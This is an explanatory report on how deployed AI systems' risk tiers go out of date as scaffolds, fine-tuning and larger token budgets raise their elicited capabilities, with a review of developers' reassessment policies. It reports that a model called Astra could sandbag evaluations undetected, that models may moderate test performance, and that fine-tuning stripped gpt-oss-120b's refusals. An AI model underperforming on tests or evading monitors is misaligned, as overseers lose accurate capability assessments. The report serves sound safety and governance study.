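# Reassigning risk tiers to deployed AI systems as elicited capabilities change

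## What is a risk tier, and how can it go out of date?

A risk tier is a class that a developer or regulator assigns to an AI system according to the harm the system could enable. The tier determines which safeguards the system needs to limit misuse or theft of the model, such as filters on dangerous requests, checks on who gets access, and security around the model's files. Developers usually assign the tier shortly before release, based on tests of what the system can do. After release, people keep finding ways to get more out of the same system, so the tier may no longer match the harm the system could enable, even though it still determines the safeguards. Reclassification means moving a released system to a higher or lower tier.

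The practice is only a few years old. In 2023, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of companies publishing policies for severe AI risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's comparison of such policies, covers twelve developers. Nine of them set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a system moves into a higher tier.

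### From a test result to a set of safeguards

In principle, a risk tier reflects expected harm, which depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a scheme that accepts an 85% chance of a minor harm or a 1% chance of a serious one, but rejects a 95% chance of the minor harm or a 5% chance of the serious one. The nuclear and aviation industries use such estimates. For some AI risks the estimates are too uncertain to use this way, and developers have mostly tested models' capabilities and treated them as a stand-in for harm.

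The developer compares test results with a capability threshold to determine the tier, which in turn determines the safeguards. This comparison also requires judgement. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), automated tests have preset scores that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. An internal committee weighs the results with other evidence and can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, before reaching a view. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

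*Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI assessed a model called Astra in the summer of 2026 and chose safeguards based on the results. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second set from 20 more recent serious flaws. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the company's highest cybersecurity threshold. It delayed parts of the model's development and release, added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, and initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

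Companies and lawmakers draw their lines in different places:

- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs mitigations with four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems in high-stakes settings that could carry out sabotage, and automated research.
- OpenAI has two levels, High for abilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and Critical for those that could open unprecedented ones.
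- Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, has critical capability levels for severe harm and tracked capability levels for harm that is significant but less than severe.
- The European Union's AI Act has a single class, general-purpose models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model belongs to it once training has used enough computation.

The European class depends on the computation used to train a model, which stays the same when somebody finds a better way to use the finished model. The other tiers depend on capabilities, so they can be updated when this happens. The EU's Code of Practice partly fills this gap. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes a measure in the Code that requires signatories to define measurable tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached.

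A tier is also useful only if it changes how the developer handles the system. OpenAI removed its "low" and "medium" levels in 2025 because they had not affected how the company ran its safety work.

### One model, a year apart

Suppose a developer tests a hypothetical model, Larch, for the dangerous ability to break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The test has 40 practice networks, and the capability threshold is breaking into 20 of them. Larch breaks into 9, so the developer puts it in the lower tier and releases it in January with ordinary filters.

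Those 9 successes depended on elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do through prompting, scaffolding, fine-tuning, tools or extra computation. A system's elicited capability is what it has been shown to do under a stated elicitation effort. The effort for Larch was modest, with a plain prompt, a command line and one attempt per network.

By the following January, users are getting much more out of Larch. Somebody writes a scaffold, software around a model that lets it plan, use tools, keep notes and retry, and Larch gets into 14 networks. With two more tools, a scanner for known flaws and a program for inspecting other software as it runs, it gets into 18. A larger computing budget allows 50 attempts per network instead of one, and the score rises to 22. One customer then fine-tunes Larch, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data,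 in this case records of successful break-ins. That version gets into 26.

The elicitation gap is *R* − *M*, where *M* is the score measured in testing and *R* is the best score users can reach at a given date. If *T* is the threshold, the tier is too low whenever *M* < *T* ≤ *R*. If skilled users could already have reached 12 in the week of release, Larch began with a gap of 3 and a correct tier. A year later the gap is 17 and the tier is too low, although the developer's file still shows a score of 9.

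Developers know that their tests can understate a model's capabilities. OpenAI tests with the best scaffolds it can find, on a version of the model that rarely refuses, and still regards any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Google acknowledges that outsiders may put far more effort into elicitation than the company puts into assessing risk.

One remedy is a safety margin. Google sets alert thresholds a little below its critical levels, and Caputo and colleagues would widen the margin as the tiers get more severe. It is hard to know how wide the margin should be. To allow for a gap of 17, Larch's developer would have needed an alert threshold of 3 networks out of 40, which would also flag many models that never come near 20. Anthropic once wrote a sixfold buffer into its policy but removed it in 2024, saying the science of testing could not yet support a precise figure.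 How fast real models gain ability after release therefore has to be measured.

### Four ways a tier becomes wrong

**The weights change.** A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A developer may ship a new version under the old name, or a customer may fine-tune the model. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify its weights, a stranger can also change it without telling anyone. The risk itself changes when the new weights come into use. What counts as "the same model" is partly a convention. Google treats versions as one model if their base abilities come mainly from the same original training run, and it checks new versions for material gains.

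**The system around the weights changes.** This includes changes to Larch's scaffold, tools and computing budget, and any new permission to act on a user's behalf. Here too, the risk itself changes. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and, according to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), added an appendix on 29 September about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Astra was already rated Critical for cybersecurity, so the agents could not raise that tier. Adding them to a model just under a threshold might well push it over.

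A system's surroundings include the people who might misuse it. Caputo and colleagues recommend that developers and regulators reassess a released system when a skilled malicious group appears or when somebody discovers a new jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's refusals. Neither event makes the model more capable, but both make harm more likely, so a tier based on capability alone would not reflect the added risk.

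**The system stays the same, but better tests reveal more.** Suppose outside testers get Larch to break into 21 networks using only methods that were already public in its first January. The risk hasn't changed since then, so Larch was in the wrong tier from the start and the developer has only now found out.

Late discoveries have several causes. Abilities can be "jagged", meaning strong on one task and weak on a similar one, so a test may measure only the weak one. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In trials that pushed Astra to evade its monitors, OpenAI found that the model could sandbag without being detected. Evaluators can also make mistakes. Nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health evaluations that it had misconfigured. Those scores had no bearing on Astra's cybersecurity tier, but similar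 errors could occur in other tests.

A higher score is a late discovery if a capable user could have reached it on release day. It reflects a real change if the method for reaching it did not yet exist, in which case the risk grew when the method arrived. Many cases will be a mixture. The distinction still matters in practice, because a late discovery means that users had the dangerous ability all along, behind safeguards meant for a less capable model. The developer then has a period of past use to examine, and reason to doubt its results for other models that went through the same test. After a real change, the original tier remains sound for the earlier period.

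**The definition of the tier changes.** The system and its surroundings stay the same, but people change the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic relaxed its threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. Crossing the threshold had automatically required stricter safeguards. After the change, it required further evaluation and faster preparation of those safeguards, because the company had decided that abilities at that level did not yet need them. Anthropic also revised its thresholds for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 and for automated research in July. Under the July wording, AI progress at a constant or slowing pace does not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. OpenAI's levels may change too, since the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era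 of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its framework to reflect what future models can do.

Redrawing the line between tiers reflects, at most, a discovery about the threat, such as that less help than people had assumed is enough to cause a disaster. It doesn't mean that the risk has changed or that someone has made a late discovery about the system. Anyone who counts reclassifications should count these cases separately, because otherwise a change in the wording of a tier's definition will look like a change in a model.

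### Tiers that are too high

A tier can also become too high. If software makers fix the flaws that Larch relied on, it can no longer enter networks it could enter last year. Whether its tier reflects this depends on how the developer worded the threshold. OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity refers to "reasonably hardened targets", and the standard for a hardened target rises as defenders improve. Its High level for biology compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a model that meets the threshold continues to meet it even if better vaccines and stricter checks on laboratory orders have made an attack much harder to carry out.

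Improved safeguards raise a similar problem. In Caputo and colleagues' scheme, a developer can move a system into a lower tier by adding mitigations that reduce its risk. Google defines its levels by what a model could do without mitigations, so a stronger filter does not change the level and counts only towards the decision to release. Two identical systems could therefore be in different tiers without either developer making a mistake.

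OpenAI also reserves the right, under certain conditions, to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection. OpenAI's model would still be as dangerous as before, so its tier would not be too high. The only change is that one company's restraint would do less good.

### What credit ratings add

Finance has decades of experience with labels that go out of date. A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay. The borrower, called the issuer, is a company or government that raises money by selling bonds. S&P's scale runs from AAA, the strongest grade, through AA, A, BBB and so on down to D, for default, which means that the issuer has failed to pay as promised. Grades of BBB− and above are called investment grade. The line at BBB− works rather like a capability threshold, because many funds have rules restricting what they may hold below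 it. An upgrade moves an issuer towards AAA, and a downgrade moves it towards D.

Rating agencies publish how issuers move between rating classes in a transition matrix, a table showing the share of issuers in each class that end a period in each other class. Most agencies work under an issuer-pays arrangement, in which the rated company pays the rater. In AI, the developer usually judges its own system, sometimes with help from an assessor, an outside organisation that tests the system or reviews the developer's risk judgement. Both fields need a review cadence (the longest time allowed between scheduled reviews) and triggers (stated events or measurements that start a review sooner).

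A credit rating falls when an issuer becomes riskier to lend to, say from BBB to BB, but an AI system's risk tier rises when the system becomes more dangerous. "Upgrading" an AI system could therefore suggest that it has become either safer or more dangerous, so it is clearer to use "upgrade" and "downgrade" only for credit ratings and to say that AI systems move to a higher or lower tier.

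## How much can a released model's capabilities grow without a new model?

Larch, the hypothetical model, went from 9 networks to 26 in a year. For real models, the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change one finished model's scaffold, tools, fine-tuning or computing budget. The gains range from nothing measurable to nearly double the original score, and one of the larger ones cost less than $40. Nearly all of these experiments compare ways of using a model at about the same date, so they show how large an elicitation gap can be but are weak evidence of how fast it grows after release.

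### Compute-equivalent gain

An early attempt to put such gains on one scale came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques for improving a finished model, covering tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Ten extra points on a mathematics test are hard to compare with ten extra points on a reading test, so they converted each improvement into training computation. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement without the technique. The calculation has four steps:

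1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with an amount of computation *C*, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance *p\** of a model trained with the same computation, with the technique.
3. Estimate the training computation *C′* that a model would need to reach *p\** without the technique.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

Toolformer is a small language model that its developers fine-tuned to use five tools, including a calculator, a search engine and a translator. With these tools, it outperformed GPT-3, a much larger model without tools, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, while training Toolformer's underlying model took about 1.5 × 10²², so the compute-equivalent gain was more than 20. The fine-tuning used only about 0.1% as much computation as the original training. Toolformer showed no significant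 gain on translation, despite having a translator.

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues could measure had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost. Many techniques added nothing to the cost of producing an answer, but generating 100 candidate solutions and picking the best one multiplied it by about 200. These estimates are rough because they come from published results rather than new experiments, and the researchers had little confidence in any single figure.

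Later results made the measure less useful. Asking a model to reason step by step had a gain of about 9 on some mathematics problems, but Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated the estimate with newer models. Developers now train many models to reason this way before release, so the benefit is already in the score that determines the tier. For some agent tasks, the gain cannot be calculated because a language model cannot do them without a scaffold, which leaves no *p* to start from. Scores also depend heavily on how much computation a model may use per task, so *p* and *p\** both vary with that budget. The experiments from 2025 and 2026 therefore mostly report scores under stated conditions, without converting them into training computation.

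### Scaffolds

Many scaffold comparisons use SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests whether a model can fix real bugs in existing software. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 33% with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, lists GPT-4o scores from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports differences of up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. On SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming scaffold.

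A new scaffold requires no training, so its cost is mainly the labour of writing it and any extra computation it uses. Davidson and colleagues estimated that LATS, a scaffold that explores many possible courses of action before choosing one, made running the model on each programming problem about 80 times as expensive.

Newer models may gain less from a better scaffold. In the survey, scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and some of that spread may reflect differences between the two models. In February 2026, METR (2026) tested this more directly by comparing its own general-purpose scaffolds with the specialised ones that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their models. It ran Opus 4.5 in a simple loop and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in METR's Triframe scaffold and in OpenAI's Codex. Neither specialised scaffold did significantly better. When METR repeatedly resampled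 the results to estimate their uncertainty, Claude Code beat the simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

METR also tested whether the limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, had reduced Claude Code's performance. Raising the limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary result. Opus 4.5 gained almost ten points from Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro but nothing detectable on METR's tasks. The tasks and the comparison scaffolds both differed, so a scaffold's benefit in one setting does not reliably predict its benefit in another. METR's tests also ran without human input, whereas people who use Claude Code and Codex often check the work as it proceeds.

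Small tests make these comparisons less certain. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes an experiment with three models, four scaffolds and 15 simulated customer-service tasks. The largest scaffold effect was on GPT-4o, whose score moved from 0.400 to 0.667, a difference of four tasks, when only the scaffold changed. But rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nothing changed moved its score from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks due to chance alone.

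A model's average score may also rise while it still fails the hardest tasks. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) distinguishes scaffolds that make a model more reliable on tasks it could already solve from scaffolds that let it solve new ones. In its experiments, an optimised scaffold could beat a stronger intervention, such as a larger model, when each system had one attempt, but lose when each had many. Average gains also hid weak results on hard tasks. A scaffold that made Larch's occasional break-ins reliable would raise its one-attempt score, perhaps past the threshold. But Larch might still break into only those networks that a user could already enter with it in 50 attempts.

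A developer also can't measure the benefit of a scaffold once and add it to every model's score. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined how agents reproduce the results of published research. With Claude Code, Opus 4.6 took 41% of its answers from the text output of unmodified code and read 3% from an image of a figure. With another scaffold, the same model took 21% from the text output and read 31% from images. A developer has to test the model and scaffold together, because the scaffold limited which ways of getting an answer were available and the model determined how well each one worked.

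### Fine-tuning and tools

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured what an attacker could gain on a very small budget. The study tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, on 36 security puzzles from a competition for high-school students. The model initially solved 58% of the puzzles in a single attempt. With computation equal to eight hours on one H100, a chip commonly used for AI, the best methods raised that figure by more than 40%, which puts it above 80%. The computation cost less than $36, and the methods needed no help from experts or a stronger model.

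Part of this gain came from letting the model retry after a failure, and improvements were smaller when it had only one attempt. Some real targets allow retries, such as a program that an attacker has copied and can test in private, but others lock an account or raise an alarm after a few failures. Returns also diminished as spending on repeated attempts rose. The puzzles were far easier than the attacks described in developers' cybersecurity thresholds, so the experiment is better evidence that a model can be improved cheaply than that a model of this kind would change tier.

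Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, whose weights nobody can recall once they are public, OpenAI tried to raise the model's risk tier to High for biology or cybersecurity by fine-tuning it. For this test, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for successful answers. One round of this training brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while preserving the model's general abilities.

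For biology, the researchers then trained the model on specialist data and on using a web browser. The original model had scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version scored higher than the experts, who got about 20%, but it remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned model with o3, an earlier model it had already judged to be below High. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of the company's biology tests and did worse on the others.

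Cybersecurity scores hardly changed. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error. It still could not break into any of the simulated networks without hints. Further fine-tuning on worked examples added at most four percentage points, as did a scaffold that compared several possible next steps. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles.

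OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either area. The model's tier therefore stayed the same, even though the work used much more money and expertise than Wei and colleagues had assumed.

The researchers' explanation for the difference between biology and cybersecurity is useful for other models too. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Removing refusals could not help with the cybersecurity puzzles, because the original model never refused them. The browser helped little, because the fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of its runs and found helpful information in only 4%. Gpt-oss had also been trained extensively in general agent skills before release, and most of its remaining failures involved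 poor time management, mishandled tools and giving up too early, which a few weeks of specialist practice would not necessarily correct. Models with less of this general training, probably including Qwen, have more to gain.

OpenAI's result is still a lower bound. Wallace and colleagues used basic scaffolds and a fairly small set of training tasks, none of which involved previously unknown flaws in real software. They also did not restore the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Their test used the methods of August 2025, and anyone who kept a copy of the weights can apply newer ones.

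### Computation at the time of use

A user can also let a model work for longer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied this in most detail. Its work with the security company Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), found that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do in cybersecurity. AISI extended this work to other subjects in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026).

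The researchers ran six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general academic knowledge, and added earlier results from two sets of cybersecurity tasks. They gave the models between ten and a thousand times the usual token budget. A simple scaffold summarised earlier work when a model ran short of memory and let it submit new answers after a failure. They didn't tailor the scaffold to each benchmark, so a determined user might do better. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives the main results:

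| Tasks | Token budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Raised from 1 million to 10 million | Performance rose by about 25% |
| Mathematics and academic questions | Raised from 1 million to as much as 5 million | Performance rose by about 22% |
| AISI's short cybersecurity tasks | 10 million or more, up to 50 million | About 8% of tasks became solvable only in this range |
| The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours | At least 30 million | No model finished with less |
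| HealthBench, a set of medical conversations | Raised beyond the usual budget | No further gain |

A cybersecurity run with 50 million tokens costs about $10 on average and $60 at most, according to *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, an outside summary of the March results.

AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, a one-hour task needs millions and a week's work needs billions. A model with a small token budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first, and those tasks are often the most relevant to a dangerous-capability threshold. On MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that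 earlier models could not.

Extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack. In its cybersecurity tests, AISI told models when they had succeeded, which made it easier to search for a solution. Attackers often get the same information, since a successful break-in gives them access. Biology provides fewer such checks. When Wallace and colleagues had many copies of gpt-oss answer biology questions and took the most common answer, the scores did not improve.

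*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar contrast within cybersecurity. Higher spending raised success on Cybench, a set of attack puzzles, but did not meaningfully improve results on a set of defensive tasks. Most models stopped gaining on Cybench after about 50 tool calls, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving more puzzles after 800, so a test with a limit high enough for one model can still underestimate another.

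Most of these gains were possible at release but discovered later, since anyone willing to spend $60 could have run a model with 50 million tokens on the day it came out. Real growth comes later, as token prices fall and more people can afford large budgets. AISI also found that newer models usually gain more from extra computation than older ones, so a developer that tests each new model with the same small budget will underestimate its models by a growing margin.

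### Time horizons and the 3.6-month doubling

The best-known figure for the speed of AI progress is the doubling time of METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to do it, and defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records their times. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

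A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time, on average, on tasks that take people two hours. It does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours, since models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. Success rates also vary between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that horizons can differ by a large factor between subjects and between groups of human experts.

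Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year. METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025 was a doubling every seven months.

This is the rate for successive models. Each point on METR's chart is a different model, plotted at its release date, so the trend reflects everything developers improved between releases, including training. It does not show how a released model's capabilities change over time. If Larch could do one-hour tasks in January, the trend is no reason to expect it to do ten-hour tasks by the following January.

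METR has measured some models twice, but those results don't provide a growth rate either. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using more tasks and new testing software. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributed the changes mainly to the new tasks and random variation. Even on identical tasks, changing the testing software lowered o3's horizon from 94 to 78 minutes.

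The uncertainty in each time horizon estimate would make a good deal of growth hard to detect. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all the models alike largely cancels out of the trend, but it still matters when judging whether one model has crossed a fixed threshold.

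AISI's cybersecurity data allow a rough comparison between the gains from new models and the gains from giving an existing model more tokens. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon for 80% success had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did considerably better than that trend. AISI also found that one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when it raised the token limit twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million. That sixfold rise is about 2.6 doublings, so the higher limit improved performance on these tasks about as much as a year of new models would at the 4.7-month rate.

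Progress in new models can also improve old ones. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning a small model on detailed explanations written by a larger one gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 10, at about 2.5% of the original training cost. Wallace and colleagues used o3 to create some of the training data for gpt-oss. Older models could therefore improve faster when new models advance quickly, though the size of this effect is unclear.

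### From higher scores to greater harm

Some risk tiers concern what people can do with a model's help, so a model's higher score is a problem only if people can do more with that model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help novices with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

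Models of that generation had already outperformed experts on written biology benchmarks. In the laboratory, 4 of the 77 participants with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish.

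Participants had trouble getting accurate, specific help. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials for a DNA assembly task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. These users got less out of the models than expected from the benchmarks, so a developer that raised a biology tier on benchmark scores alone might have overestimated the help available to novices.

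The trial does not justify ignoring higher scores. So few people completed the central tasks that it could have missed a moderate effect, and the pooled range includes a more than twofold increase. The participants used models from mid-2025, and experienced scientists might get more from those same models. In cybersecurity there are fewer steps between a score and harm, because the model can carry out the attack itself without anyone needing laboratory skill, though solving a puzzle is still weaker evidence than breaking into a defended network.

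### What is known about the rate

To measure how fast a fixed model's capabilities grow, researchers would have to test it on the same tasks at several dates, each time with the best methods then available. None of these experiments did that, so the same scores can fit very different growth rates, as with AISI's sixfold rise. If users took a year to adopt the larger budget, the horizon they could reach doubled about every 4.6 months. If skilled users adopted it in the first week, the model's capabilities hardly grew at all and the original test's budget was too small.

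Growth may not be smooth enough for a doubling time to describe it well. A new scaffold, a useful tool or a price cut can raise a model's elicited capability within days, and further work with the same method then brings diminishing returns. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) warns that capable models may moderate their performance in evaluations, which would make growth harder to measure.

There is better evidence about which models have room to grow than about how much a given model will grow. A model has the most room if it had little agent training before release, its developer tested it on a small budget, and the dangerous tasks allow many attempts with a clear sign of success. It has less if its developer has already tried hard to elicit its abilities, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or if it cannot easily check its answers. A particular model's capabilities could plausibly grow anywhere from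 not at all to several-fold in a year, so anyone who sets a review interval from a growth rate has to assume the rate.

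## What do current rules require developers to recheck after release?

Nobody has measured how fast a model's capabilities grow after release, so the rules for rechecking released models rely on calendar dates, lists of events and the developer's judgement. Most of these rules come from developers' own safety policies. Laws in the European Union and California give some of these policies legal force but leave much of the detail to the developers.

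Larch, the hypothetical model, passed its capability threshold because of its users' work, without any change by the developer. To tell whether a rule would catch such a case, it helps to know what starts a new assessment, how often one is due, whether it covers released models, and whether better elicitation alone is enough to start one. The table compares two versions of Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and *Frontier Governance Framework*. The latter explains how OpenAI complies with laws in California and the EU.

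| Policy | What starts an assessment | Longest interval | Released models | Better elicitation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025, since replaced) | A fourfold rise in effective compute, six months of elicitation gains, or an officer's decision | Six months | Covered | Enough after six months |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | The reporting schedule, or a new model that is significantly more capable or risky | Six months | Covered in regular reports | Waits for the next report |
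| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold | None | Covered if OpenAI changes the model or how it offers it | Not enough |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Reasonable grounds to think the case for accepting the risk no longer holds | Six months, with exceptions | Covered, but the six-monthly check is only for the most capable | Unclear |

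### Anthropic's change from triggers to reports

Under version 2.2, which applied until February 2026, Anthropic committed to preliminary checks on both new and existing models. A model then needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have gone through one. Either of two conditions was enough:

- The model's results on automated tests in risky subjects had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold rise in effective compute.
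- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

Effective compute combines the computation used in training with improvements in algorithms. A fourfold rise means that a model performs as well on the relevant tasks as the earlier one would have with four times the training computation. This measure resembles Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain, by which a single new technique is often worth more than a fourfold rise. But Anthropic planned to track effective compute during a model's original training, which would miss gains from a scaffold written after release. The company had no precise measure of such gains, so it used calendar time instead.

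If Larch's developer had followed this policy, the six-month condition would have required a new comprehensive assessment in July, regardless of who wrote the scaffold. In such an assessment, Anthropic had to show that realistic attackers could not get dangerous results even with scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. It also had to allow for improvements in the months after testing and informally forecast how much scores would rise before the next round. If it could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, Anthropic had to treat the model as having crossed it.

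Anthropic removed both conditions in version 3.0, in February 2026. The policy's changelog describes that version as a comprehensive rewrite and gives no reason for dropping the fourfold trigger. Under version 3.4, Anthropic instead publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, and some internal models, including any that carry out large-scale research without human direction. For each model or group of similar models, Anthropic presents test results, describes the safeguards and analyses the remaining risk.

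Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still requires a review of released models at least every six months, but version 3.4 requires less of that review than version 2.2 did. Version 2.2 required tests with the elicitation a realistic attacker could manage. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to document its evaluations and other evidence but doesn't specify that older models must be retested, so a report could rely on scores from the week of release. Anthropic also promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. Ignoring a well-known new scaffold would be hard to reconcile with that promise, but Anthropic still decides how much testing to do.

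The policy also provides for updates between reports, but these would not cover an old public model that has become more capable. Anthropic publishes an update when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose main risks it has already analysed in public. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed. An old public model is neither newly released nor internal, and even a large improvement would rarely make it more capable than the company's newest model.

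Anthropic could respond to such an improvement at once, but it would not have to publish anything about it until the next regular report. If somebody found a much better scaffold the day after a report's coverage date, the wait could be about seven months, because that report could take up to 30 days to come out and the next one up to six months more.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, if no existing safeguards report addresses the risks. For a released model, the examples are letting customers fine-tune it, publishing its weights or adding significant features, all of which are changes made by OpenAI. A better scaffold written by a customer is not a new deployment by OpenAI, and the framework sets no date by which the company must test the model again. OpenAI does promise to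 watch for new elicitation techniques and to "reassess our evaluations as needed". That should improve the tests for its next model, but it does not commit OpenAI to running the improved tests on models it has already released.

A footnote covers models that OpenAI makes from an existing one, for example by fine-tuning it, distilling it (training a smaller model to imitate it) or quantising it (storing its weights less precisely so that it costs less to run). If OpenAI has judged the original to be below High, the new version will "ordinarily" need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have increased significantly.

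This presumption is reasonable for distilled and quantised models, which usually perform no better than the original. It is riskier for fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning can improve capabilities a great deal or hardly at all. Testing is usually the best way to find out whether a model has improved, but the footnote gives OpenAI less reason to test. The framework does cover incremental updates and distilled models with unexpectedly large gains, but only once someone has noticed those gains.

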